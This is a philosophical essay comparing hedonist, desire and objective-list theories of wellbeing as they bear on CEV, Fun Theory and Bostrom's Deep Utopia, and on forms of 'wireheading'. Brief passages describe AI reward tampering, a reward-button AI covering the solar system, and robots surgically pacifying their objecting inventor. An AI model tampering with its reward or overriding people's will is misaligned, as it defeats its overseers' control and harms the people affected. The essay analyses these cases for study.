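# Theories of wellbeing behind three visions of benevolent superintelligence

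## The three visions, the three theories and the meaning of wireheading

In philosophy, wellbeing is what is good for a person in itself. This excludes money, which is useful only for what it buys. Giving money away may be morally good and may make the world better, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, it is an open question whether giving is good for the giver. A theory of wellbeing tries to say what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it.

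Doctors, parents and governments rarely have to choose between such theories, because the things that rival theories recommend usually occur together. As the Happier Lives Institute observes in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible theory. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, could separate these things. It could make people happy without success or love, or change their desires to match the world as it is. Anyone who uses a superintelligence to benefit people has to know which of these results would be good for them. Three well-known texts describe a benevolent superintelligence, or the world it might make possible.

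### The three texts

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had matured together. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and a founder of the Singularity Institute, which published the paper and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper is informal and provisional, and Yudkowsky remarks partway through that his views have already changed since he began writing it. It states what a "Friendly" AI would be for and leaves out how to build one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, later restated the proposal, usually shortened to CEV, as a goal for people extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets.

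Fun theory is a series of essays, also by Yudkowsky, on what would make a very long, technologically unlimited life worth living. He published them as blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009, including *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* (2009). He wrote them partly because people may lose the will to work for a future worth having if nobody can picture one. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a page on the forum that now hosts the essays, cites the complaint of George Orwell and others that writers cannot imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky also condensed his advice into "31 Laws of Fun", which LessWrong describes as a summary for futurists and for writers who want to invent a good society.

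Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024) is a book by an academic philosopher, written in an unusual form. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), presents much of it as a week of lectures by a professor who shares his name. Students interrupt, talk among themselves between lectures and read stories that Bostrom includes in the book. Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which we have got past the dangers of AI, technology is mature and practical tasks no longer need human effort, and he asks what people would then have left to live for.

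### Three theories and two questions

The usual classification of theories of wellbeing comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who sorted them into three kinds in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984). Although the text is only a ten-page appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, it has become influential in its own right, as Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*.

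Hedonism is the theory that only a person's own pleasure and pain make their life go better or worse. Pleasure covers much more than bodily sensation. Parfit's examples include listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy.

Parfit's second kind of theory ties wellbeing to the fulfilment of desires. Informed-desire theory is the version on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they would want if they were adequately informed and thinking clearly. A desire is fulfilled only if the wanted thing really happens, so on this theory someone who wants their friends to be honest is worse off if those friends lie, even if the person never finds out.

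Objective-list theory holds that several things are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His candidates for what is bad for a person include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* separates four meanings of "objective": not up to the subject, not a mental state, knowable by others, and a proper matter for others to interfere in. Only the first is part of the definition of objective-list theory. A list theorist can therefore hold that friendship would be good for a recluse and also that nobody may force friends on him, which matters when the possible enforcer is a superintelligence.

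Parfit closes by sketching a hybrid theory, on which a person benefits only when something worthwhile is combined with a favourable attitude to it.

These labels hide a further distinction, emphasised by the philosopher Roger Crisp in 2006, between the enumerative question of which things are good for people and the explanatory question of what makes those things good for them. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, shows that people who agree on the first question can give very different answers to the second. If everyone agrees that pleasure is good for people, one person may explain this by the way pleasure feels, another by the fact that people desire it, another by its objective value, and another, in Woodard's example, by a decision of the god Dionysus. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, compares the distinction to one in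 morality. The Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while the divine-command theory explains what makes any act wrong, so it would be unhelpful to classify the two together.

A person can accept a list of goods and still hold that desire is what makes them good. Suppose Ruth and Omar both list friendship, knowledge and achievement. Ruth thinks friendship is good for people because they would want it if they were well informed. Omar thinks well-informed people want friendship because it is good for them. They will give the same advice as long as well-informed people want friends. But suppose they meet a recluse who understands what friendship is like and still doesn't want it. Ruth has to conclude that friendship isn't good for him, while Omar concludes that it is and that the recluse is missing something.

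Parfit describes the same reversal with deception. A desire theorist holds that deception is bad for people because they do not want to be deceived, while a list theorist holds that people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them. He adds that the two theories could lead to the same recommendations and still be different theories.

Fletcher thinks this undermines Parfit's classification. As he reads them, hedonism and objective-list theory identify which things are good for people, whereas desire theory explains why they are good, so the classification compares unlike things. He counts hedonism as a list theory with only one item on its list. Woodard would drop the threefold division because he finds it too narrow and too confusing. A desire theorist could reply that "whatever the person desires" also answers the enumerative question. Fletcher calls that answer "a spare wheel",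 since anyone who already has the explanation learns nothing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less strict and allows that one theory can take either form, provided its holder makes clear which things are good and why.

The relaxed view is enough for reading visions of the future. Parfit's labels are still the ones most people know, and they do no harm to readers who ask both the enumerative and the explanatory question of each text. Readers who ask only the first may misjudge an author's theory, because an author who fills a utopia with friendship, learning and adventure has answered the enumerative question but may hold any view on the explanatory one. A machine that worked out what people would want if well informed might return exactly Ruth and Omar's list, and someone who saw only the output could easily mistake its designer for an objective-list theorist.

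### Two senses of wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, put electrodes into the brains of rats and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, above all the septal area, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, some of them hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments by other researchers, some rats pressed for current when they could have eaten. These experiments measured lever-pressing, not whether the current felt good to the rats. Journalists inferred at once that it did, and wrote of a pleasure centre in the brain.

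The human version and the name come from science fiction. In Larry Niven's Known Space stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that sends current to that pleasure centre. One of the stories, from 1969, is about a man who starved to death, grinning, with the device still in his skull.

Writers on AI then broadened the term "wireheading". Tomasik (2014), in an essay on faked reward signals, applies it both to people who take drugs or stimulate their own brains and to artificial agents. His artificial example is an agent that can rewrite the code that reports its reward. If the agent's goal is a high reported number, the quickest way to achieve it is to make the code always report the maximum. If the agent judges the rewrite by its current goals for the outside world, it will refuse, because it would stop pursuing those goals afterwards.

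Such tampering is a fault in the machine's own motivation. The machine receives the false reward, and people are bystanders or victims. In an example from Yudkowsky's paper on CEV, an AI whose makers press a "reward button" whenever it pleases them may end up covering the solar system with ever larger representations of total reward. No people survive in that scenario, so none receive false happiness.

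Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky discusses a different failure, using Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress, but disregard other things people love, such as liberty. In Williamson's story, they operate on the brain of their inventor, who now opposes them, and he wakes up content. This time the person meant to benefit receives the counterfeit, if his contentment is one. The robots have done what their maker asked, without tampering with any reward of their own.

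Theories of wellbeing matter only to the second failure. To stop a machine from forging its own reward, an engineer needs to know how the machine's goals work, but doesn't need to know what is good for people. Whether Williamson's inventor was better off after the operation depends on what was good for him.

Wireheading in this second sense is an intervention on a person that raises some sign or part of wellbeing but leaves wellbeing itself no higher than an available alternative would. A sign might be a smile, a questionnaire score or a pattern of brain activity. A part counts towards wellbeing but isn't the whole of it, as with pleasure for someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship count too.

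The definition leaves "wellbeing itself" unspecified, and a case from Parfit shows why this matters. A man in exile can never learn what becomes of his children, whom he tried hard to bring up well. Their lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes as a parent. Suppose, adding to Parfit's case, that a kind official forges a letter saying the children are flourishing, and the man is happy for the rest of his life. On hedonism, the letter has done him good, because his experience is better and nothing else counts. On a desire theory, it has given him peace of mind, which he may have wanted, but it hasn't made him a successful parent, which he did want, or given him the truth, which he perhaps wanted too. A list theory that counts deception as bad has to weigh it against his happiness, if happiness is on the list. Even when all these facts are settled, whether the official has wireheaded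 the exile depends on which theory is true, so calling something wireheading presupposes a view about what wellbeing is.

A pleasure must fail to deliver wellbeing to be counterfeit in the sense that should worry a benefactor. Another approach is to ask what the faked signal was originally for, and Tomasik reports a friend's suggestion along these lines. People evolved pleasures that once tracked survival and reproduction, and junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control now supply the pleasures without the results. By that standard, much of modern life is wireheading. The standard is coherent, but it measures success at spreading genes, which Tomasik himself remarks he doesn't care about for its own sake. A couple who use contraception have not lost anything that was good for them merely because sexual pleasure evolved through its link to reproduction.

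The phrase "an available alternative" must also refer to a fixed, ordinary alternative rather than the best possible act. A superintelligence could do almost anything, so nearly every kindness it does is worse than something else it could have done. If the comparison were with the best possible act, giving someone a pleasant afternoon would count as wireheading whenever the superintelligence could have provided a cure for cancer instead.

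### Four test interventions

The same four cases can be applied to every theory and text. In each, the technology works, lasts for the rest of the person's life and leaves nobody else worse off. The alternative is the ordinary life the person would otherwise have had, with friends, work, some unhappiness, and some ambitions met and others not. Consent is a separate matter because it bears on whether anyone may carry out the intervention, which a theory of wellbeing does not settle by itself.

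The electrode case is closest to the rats. A device stimulates the person's brain to produce intense pleasure that never stops or varies, and nothing else. The person does nothing, learns nothing and meets nobody, while machines keep the body fed and healthy.

In the simulated life, a computer gives the person the experiences of a full and varied life, with work, setbacks, friendships and successes. The person believes it is all real and never learns otherwise. The friends are parts of the program and have no experiences of their own. The case derives from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine.

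The edited desire case changes what a person wants most to something they already have, while leaving their surroundings and general mood alone. Before the edit, a woman might most want to finish a history of her town, and doubt that she will. Afterwards, she most wants to live in the house where she already lives. The new desire is as strong as the old one and feels just as much her own. The Happier Lives Institute describes a related case, which it credits to Plant, in which people themselves choose to have only desires that are trivially easy to fulfil, such as the desire to have hair.

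With the raised mood baseline, a person ordinarily feels better and keeps the same abilities, relationships and knowledge. A dull Tuesday feels the way a good Saturday used to. News still moves their mood up and down, but from a higher starting point, and they can still concentrate, notice danger and care about the same people.

These cases separate things that usually go together. The electrode and the raised baseline both act on feeling, but the electrode also removes everything else. The simulated life keeps the whole range of experience but cuts its connection with the world. The edited desire matches the facts because it was changed to fit them.

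### What counts as evidence that a text holds a theory

Writers who imagine the future seldom state a theory of wellbeing, and readers readily attribute one to them. Three kinds of evidence, of differing strength, can support such an attribution.

The best evidence of a text's theory of wellbeing is an explicit statement about what is good for a person. Many statements that seem to qualify are about something else. "A superintelligence should do what people would want if they were well informed" is a policy for a machine. A hedonist could support it because they think informed people would choose pleasure, and someone else could support it because they are reluctant to impose any theory on others. On the title page of the *Fun Theory* series, Yudkowsky promises "a concrete theory of transhuman values", meaning values for people who have outgrown present human limits. A theory of values may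 also cover fairness, beauty and the fate of strangers, so the phrase alone does not commit him to a view about what benefits the person living the life. Similarly, a remark by a student in Bostrom's book is evidence only of the student's view unless something else in the book shows that Bostrom shares it.

The next kind of evidence is a premise that an argument needs. If an author argues that the forged letter left the exile worse off than silence would have, although it made him happier, the argument needs the premise that something besides experience can affect wellbeing. That premise rules out hedonism, even if the author never uses the word, but it is compatible with both desire theories and objective list theories. Woodard isolates two claims that are useful to look for. The "experience requirement" is the claim that only a person's experiences can be part of that person's wellbeing,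 and the "desire requirement" is the claim that only satisfied desires can. If an argument fails without one of these claims, readers can infer a good deal about its author's theory.

A pattern of verdicts is the weakest kind of evidence. An author who condemns the electrode, the simulated life and the edited desire, and welcomes the raised baseline, has probably told us something about which things they consider good for people. But Ruth and Omar could both reach those verdicts, so verdicts alone will rarely answer the explanatory question. A reader who infers that an author is not a hedonist because the author rejects the electrode must first rule out other reasons for rejecting it, such as a duty to be of use to other people.

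Verdicts on particular futures are also deliberately scarce in the case of CEV. Yudkowsky thought that speculating about what the procedure would decide distracted from the technical work, and he announced a fee for it on the mailing list his readers used. Ten dollars bought the right to argue about the subject for 48 hours, and a thousand dollars bought it until superintelligence arrived.

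## Hedonism and pleasure produced directly

Hedonism is the easiest of the three theories to apply to the test interventions, because a hedonist needs to know only how much pleasure and pain each person feels. Every pleasure adds to the person's wellbeing, whatever its source. A hedonist can still value friendship and knowledge highly, but only as causes of pleasure or as protection against pain.

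Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave hedonism its classic modern form, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Let h(t) stand for how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, with a negative value for pain. On Bentham's view, the wellbeing in a life that lasts until time T is then

W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

An intervention benefits the person if it increases W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes this theory from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be a counterexample to psychological hedonism, but her choice is not evidence against Bentham's formula, because the formula is about what is good for her, not what motivates her.

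### What pleasure is

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and the disagreement changes some of the verdicts.

On the felt-quality view, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Critics object that pleasures have no feeling in common. Fred Feldman imagines a man on a beach who enjoys the warmth of the sun and the smell of the salt air, which feel nothing alike. Defenders can answer, as Eden Lin does, that each enjoyment consists of a sensation and its pleasantness, and that only the sensations differ. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble also recommends the felt-quality view to hedonists, and he rests hedonism on the experience requirement.

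Plain hedonism combines Bentham's formula with the felt-quality view. On this view, the electrode is a great success if the pleasure is real, intense and lifelong, because W is then larger than in any ordinary life and the formula doesn't separately count the friends, work and learning that the person loses. The simulated life is exactly as good as a real life that feels the same, so it benefits anyone whose real life would have felt worse. The raised mood baseline is also a success, though a smaller one than the electrode.

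Under hedonism, the edited desire does not improve the wellbeing of the woman who now most wants to live in her own house. She would report getting more of what she wants, but she feels no better than before. If a benefactor edited her desires to improve her wellbeing, a plain hedonist would call it wireheading.

Feldman instead concludes from the man on the beach that pleasure is fundamentally an attitude, that of being pleased that something is so. On his view, a sensation is a pleasure only if the person is pleased to be having it. The attitude need not feel like anything, so a father can be pleased that his daughter passed an exam without any accompanying sensation. The philosopher Chris Heathwood in turn analyses this attitude as wanting something to be so and believing that it is.

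Heathwood's analysis reverses the verdict on the edited desire. The woman believes that she lives in her house, and after the edit she also wants to live there, so she has gained a pleasure even though her general mood is the same. Feldman can resist this conclusion because he denies that being pleased consists of other attitudes. On his view, she might want to live there without being especially pleased about it.

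Both philosophers can approve of the electrode if it produces the favourable attitude as well as the sensation. A device that produced only a tingle would not benefit someone who didn't care for tingling. Moods are harder for them to account for. According to a review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, psychologists often regard moods as having no object, and regard baseline mood as a major part of how well people feel. If a person's mood improves but they aren't pleased about anything new, an attitude theorist must either find an object for the good mood, such as life in general, or deny that the person is better off.

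Feldman also describes a truth-adjusted version, on which a pleasure counts for less if the person is pleased about something false. The simulated life loses much of its value on this version, since its user is pleased about friends who don't exist and successes that never happened. The pleasure from the electrode keeps its full value, because its user is pleased about a sensation they really have. A hedonist who adopts the truth adjustment to avoid endorsing illusion may therefore reject a rich imaginary life and still approve of unbroken stimulation.

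Feldman built this version for objectors and sees no need for it himself. He thinks people who object to false pleasures are judging a life from the outside when they should be imagining what it is like to live it. His reviewer objects that such adjustments rate pleasures by standards that have nothing to do with pleasure, and so abandon the idea that made hedonism appealing. Feldman replies that every basic item of value is still a pleasure or a pain. That is a fair answer to the enumerative question, because only pleasures are on the list. But if truth changes how much a pleasure is worth, pleasure alone no longer explains why the person benefits, and the theory is close to a hybrid theory.

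John Stuart Mill had already adjusted hedonism to answer critics who called it a doctrine fit for pigs. He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by most people who have experienced both. Mill can therefore call the electrode wireheading because it supplies one crude pleasure and removes the opportunity for better ones. This verdict is uncertain, though, because he doesn't specify how to weigh quantity against quality. If enough of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one, decades of stimulation may still be better. The simulated life preserves the experiences of reading, conversation and discovery, so Mill has no reason to rate it lower unless he thinks that enjoying a real discovery is a higher pleasure than enjoying an imaginary one that feels the same.

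| Version of hedonism | Electrode | Simulated life | Edited desire | Raised mood baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt quality | Success | Success if it feels better than the real alternative | Wireheading | Success |
| Attitude (Feldman) | Success if the person is pleased to have the sensation | Success if the person is pleased more, or about more | Wireheading, unless the person is also more pleased | Success if the good mood has an object |
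| Belief plus desire (Heathwood) | Success if the person wants the sensation | Success if the person believes that more of their desires have come true | Success | Success if the good mood has an object |
| Truth-adjusted attitude | Success | Probably wireheading | As for the unadjusted version | Success if the person is pleased about real things |
| Higher and lower pleasures (Mill) | Wireheading, unless quantity can outweigh quality | Success if it offers more or higher pleasures | Wireheading | Success |

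### Craving without enjoyment

A hedonist who approves of producing pleasure with an electrode can still accuse a benefactor of wireheading people, most clearly when the device makes them want stimulation without enjoying it. Olds and Milner's rats pressed a lever to receive current, but this showed only that they wanted it. Researchers needed a separate measure to find out whether the rats also liked it.

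Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, gauged the animals' pleasure from their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and his colleagues delivered liquid into each rat's mouth through a thin tube, so the rat didn't have to want it or fetch it. They filmed the rat's face and counted these reactions.

In 1989 Berridge and two colleagues used a toxin to destroy the neurons that supply most of the dopamine in rats' brains. Many scientists then regarded dopamine as the source of pleasure. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and the experimenters had to feed them by tube. But when sugar water reached their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. They seemed to still like food even though they no longer wanted it.

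Two years later Berridge and Elliot Valenstein looked for the reverse. They chose rats that ate eagerly whenever a current ran through an electrode in the hypothalamus. If the current worked by making food taste better, it should also have increased the lip-licking. It didn't, and if anything the rats showed more signs of disgust. The current made them seek food they liked no better than before. A lip movement is still only indirect evidence of how a rat feels, which is why Berridge writes "liking" in quotation marks.

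Human patients can describe what brain stimulation feels like, but the cases are few and the patients were ill. In 1972 Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, described a young man he called B-19, whose homosexuality he was trying to change. B-19 could press a button to stimulate the septal area of his brain through an electrode. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later doubted that the pleasure was intense, and suggested that the stimulation may mainly have made him want to press the button again.

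In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also had an erotic effect. At the worst times, she adjusted the device all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

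These cases show that stimulation can produce compulsion along with some pleasure and considerable distress. They don't rule out a lasting, intense and purely pleasant current, so they don't undermine the electrode test case, which stipulates that the pleasure is real. They do matter to anyone who builds such a device, because an AI that judged enjoyment by how often people chose the current could give them a lifetime of craving and record it as pleasure. Mill's test has the same weakness. It relies on the preferences of people who have tried both pleasures, and most habitual users might choose the electrode out of craving alone.

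### Nozick's experience machine

Craving without enjoyment is a failure by the hedonist's own standard. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that produces pleasure without this flaw. People float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains while they seem to write a great novel or make a friend. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, forget having chosen them, and come out briefly to choose the next two years. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

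Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into a machine that could give us any experience we wanted, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. Yudkowsky later gave a similar example of a pill that provides the joy of scientific discovery without any discovery.

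Nozick doesn't set out his argument step by step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats it as an inference to the best explanation, as do Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, and it can run as follows:

1. Most reasonable people, when they set aside their duties to others, prefer real life to a more pleasant life in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them in itself, and not only as a source of pleasure.
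3. The best explanation for its mattering to so many people is that it is good for them in itself.
4. If anything other than pleasure is good for people in itself, hedonism is false.

The first premise is a factual claim that a survey can test, and the fourth follows from the definition of hedonism. The second and third are open to rival explanations. The third is also an inference from what people care about to what benefits them, and these can differ. Someone might refuse the machine as they would a bribe, because they think accepting would be shameful, while admitting that accepting would make them better off.

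A desire theorist can agree that the machine is bad for most people and explain this by their wish to live in the real world. Nozick rejected that explanation in *The Examined Life* (1989). He wrote that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. Omar explains it in the same order, but Ruth does not. If someone would gladly plug in, a simple desire theory implies that the machine is good for them, whereas Nozick's view implies that they lose something important without minding.

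Nozick had a second objection to Bentham's formula. If two lives contain the same total happiness, W is the same for both, even if one gets steadily happier and the other steadily less happy. Nozick thought most of us would prefer the life that gets happier, and would even give up some total happiness to have it.

### What the surveys found

Nozick predicted the answer to his question without surveying people. Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tested the prediction by reversing the question. He suspected that people's answers were influenced by status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. In his survey, published in 2010, respondents imagine a visitor who tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether they would like to be unplugged.

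De Brigard's participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to unplug when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The 13% applies only to the prison version, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it as his general result.

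De Brigard concluded that people are attached to whatever life they have been living, real or not. His *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds aversion to risk as another possible cause. Each version of the original study had only 24 students, according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), so a single student separates the 54% from the 50%. Reversing the scenario also keeps the bias but makes it favor the machine. If people cling to the familiar, De Brigard's participants had a reason to stay in the machine that had nothing to do with pleasure, and about half of them still chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about.

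In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias from the thought experiment. He first gave Nozick's own version to 79 people, and 16% said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. He then changed the story in stages. Removing distractions raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12. It rose 12 more when the story added that the stranger, Boris, had already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. In this version, 54.5% of 82 people chose the machine for Boris.

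Weijers's stages give a rough idea of how much status quo bias explains. The last change, which targeted the bias directly, accounts for less than a third of the total shift in responses. The bias's share could be larger, because the switch to a stranger may also have weakened it, but much of the shift came from tidying up the story.

The philosopher Basil Smith proposed a different explanation for De Brigard's results, which is that people are rationally reluctant to leave their current life because they would lose their friends and home. Weijers tested this on American adults recruited online. Of 140 people, 42% thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine. A second group of 101 read the same story, but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. In this group, 68% would accept. In *There's No Place Like Home*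 (2019), Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does.

The higher figure fits hedonism but doesn't prove it. The machine offered convincing copies of the same family and friends in both stories, so only life outside the machine differed. A hedonist would have a reason to leave that life because it had become lonelier, and someone who agrees with Nozick would have a reason to leave it because it had lost its real relationships.

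Other results depend on the wording. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of their participants would use an experience machine, while 53% would take a pill that made them feel as good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill changes people's feelings but not their perception of the world. It is therefore closer to the raised mood baseline than to the simulated life, and its popularity is weak evidence of whether people would accept an illusion. Philosophical training doesn't seem to reduce bias much. Guido Löhr reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that professional philosophers are not immune to the biases found in everyone else. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or resisted the scenario.

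In all these surveys the machine offered more pleasure than reality, or at least seemed to. A person who chooses the machine may still think that reality is good for people, but that pleasure is better. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy. In this version, Boris had divided his time and his best experiences evenly between the machine and reality, and had to choose a new life in one or the other. Of 81 people, 73 said that the real life would be best for him. Seven of the remaining eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

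Status quo bias can't explain this result, because neither life was more familiar to Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because Rowland didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

A more serious difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that hedonism is true. If a real life and a life in the machine are equally pleasant, she should still choose the real one, because she gives up no pleasure and will be glad of her choice if hedonism turns out to be false. Her answer is the same as that of someone who is sure that reality matters. Surveys that make the machine more pleasant have the opposite fault, because they can't distinguish a hedonist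 from someone who values reality a little and pleasure a lot.

The surveys therefore weaken Nozick's first premise, since refusal is far from universal once the story is clear, but they do not show that people place no value on reality. Hedonists can also explain why reality seems valuable. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that people come to think friendship and achievement good in themselves because they generally bring pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an opponent could reverse this explanation and say that pleasure seems good because it tends to bring achievement.

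### Designed bliss

Some people who think that pleasure is what matters still reject the electrode, because they consider it a poor way to provide pleasure. David Pearce, a British philosopher, argued in his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology should abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposes a large-scale version of the raised mood baseline, which he calls "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse according to what happens to them, but they would feel wonderful even at their lowest. We now learn from pain that a hand is on a hot stove, and Pearce thinks that a dip from ecstasy to mere delight could serve the same purpose.

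Writing for the Qualia Research Institute, an organisation that studies consciousness and the nature of pleasure, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) makes a related case in *Wireheading Done Right*. He distinguishes fast euphoria (from stimulants or exercise, for example), slow euphoria (from opioids or a hug) and spiritual euphoria (from meditation or psychedelics). Drugs fail to bring lasting happiness because the brain adapts to them, so each dose does less and withdrawal brings the opposite feeling. He asserts, citing Pearce, that electrodes avoid both problems. But he rejects them as a general solution because users may neglect food, sleep and their children.

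His alternative is to redesign the brain so that each kind of euphoria wears itself out and makes the next one easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, work energetically in the morning, spend the afternoon in strange creative states and relax completely at night, feeling wonderful all day without getting stuck in any one state. He also wants people like them to keep an accurate picture of their surroundings, produce useful information and keep learning.

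Most of his reasons for this variety are about survival. He fears "pure replicators", beings that put everything into surviving and multiplying and don't care how their own experience or anyone else's feels. Blissful people who couldn't earn a living would lose out to them, and eventually nobody would be left to feel bliss. A plain hedonist can accept all of this, because someone who values only pleasure has good reason to protect the conditions that sustain it.

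These reasons apply only in a world where people must compete and look after themselves. In the electrode test case, machines keep the body fed and healthy, and a benevolent superintelligence could also keep the replicators away. Nobody would then need a dip in mood to learn that something was wrong. If one of Leona's states is more pleasant than the others, and the technology could hold her there, Bentham's formula implies that she should stay in it permanently. A hedonist could still recommend variety as a way to find better states, but only until the search was over.

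Gómez-Emilsson seems unlikely to accept that ending, and some of his reasons aren't clearly hedonist. He argues on ethical as well as practical grounds that people should be free to explore states of consciousness, so that they can have the ones that are most valuable "as judged by themselves at the time". Under plain hedonism, people's own judgements don't settle which states are most valuable, since they can be wrong about which is the most pleasant. He also writes that wireheading should not end learning. He is still a hedonist if he values learning because it leads to greater pleasures, but if he would want Leona to go on learning after she had found the best state there is, he counts knowledge as well as pleasure as good for her in itself.

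Pearce can keep his gradients without borrowing from another theory. As a negative utilitarian, he gives relieving suffering priority over creating pleasure, so once nobody suffers, he has no strong reason to insist on maximum pleasure. But that priority is part of his ethics, which concerns what we ought to do, and hedonism about wellbeing doesn't include it. By Bentham's measure, a person who feels delight is still worse off than they would be in ecstasy.

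## Informed desire and the problem of edited desires

On a desire theory, a person's good depends on what that person wants, and people want many things besides pleasure. A desire theorist can therefore hold that someone who prefers Pearce's gradients to unbroken ecstasy is better off with the gradients. This tie to the individual's desires is the theory's main attraction. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about.

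### From actual desires to an ideal adviser

The simplest desire theory takes people's desires as they are. If a person wants something and it happens, she benefits in proportion to the strength of her desire, and if it doesn't happen, she loses by the same amount. Let sᵢ be the strength of her i-th desire, and let fᵢ be 1 if the world matches that desire and −1 if it doesn't. Her wellbeing is then

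W = Σ sᵢfᵢ

Most desire theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. A skier who wants snow only so that she can ski gains nothing from a heavy snowfall if she has had to cancel her trip. Some theorists also reject adding up satisfied desires and instead ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different results, since someone may prefer a life with less total desire satisfaction.

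The formula does not refer to what the person knows. A mother who wants her son to be safe abroad has what she wants as long as he is safe, even if she is convinced that he is dead.

Actual desires often rest on ignorance. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual remedy is to define his wellbeing by what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. These must be non-evaluative facts, such as what an allergic reaction feels like, because the theory would be circular if they included facts about what is good for people.

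Heathwood thinks the simple theory can explain the pie case. Eating the pie is good for the allergic person in that it fulfils a strong desire, but the illness then frustrates many other desires, such as the desire to go for a hike, so he is worse off overall. This explanation works even if he would still want the pie after learning about the allergy.

Information can also create desires whose satisfaction wouldn't benefit the person as he is now. The philosopher James Griffin wrote in 1986 that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now, before he had acquired the taste, would do him no favour. If people benefit from whatever their informed selves want for themselves, the odd result is that Griffin benefits from eating something he doesn't like.

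In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this result by asking the informed self for advice. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. The answer can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For instance, A+ doesn't want more information, because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to have more. Philosophers call this the ideal-adviser form of the theory. Yudkowsky's CEV later applied a similar idealization to humanity as a whole.

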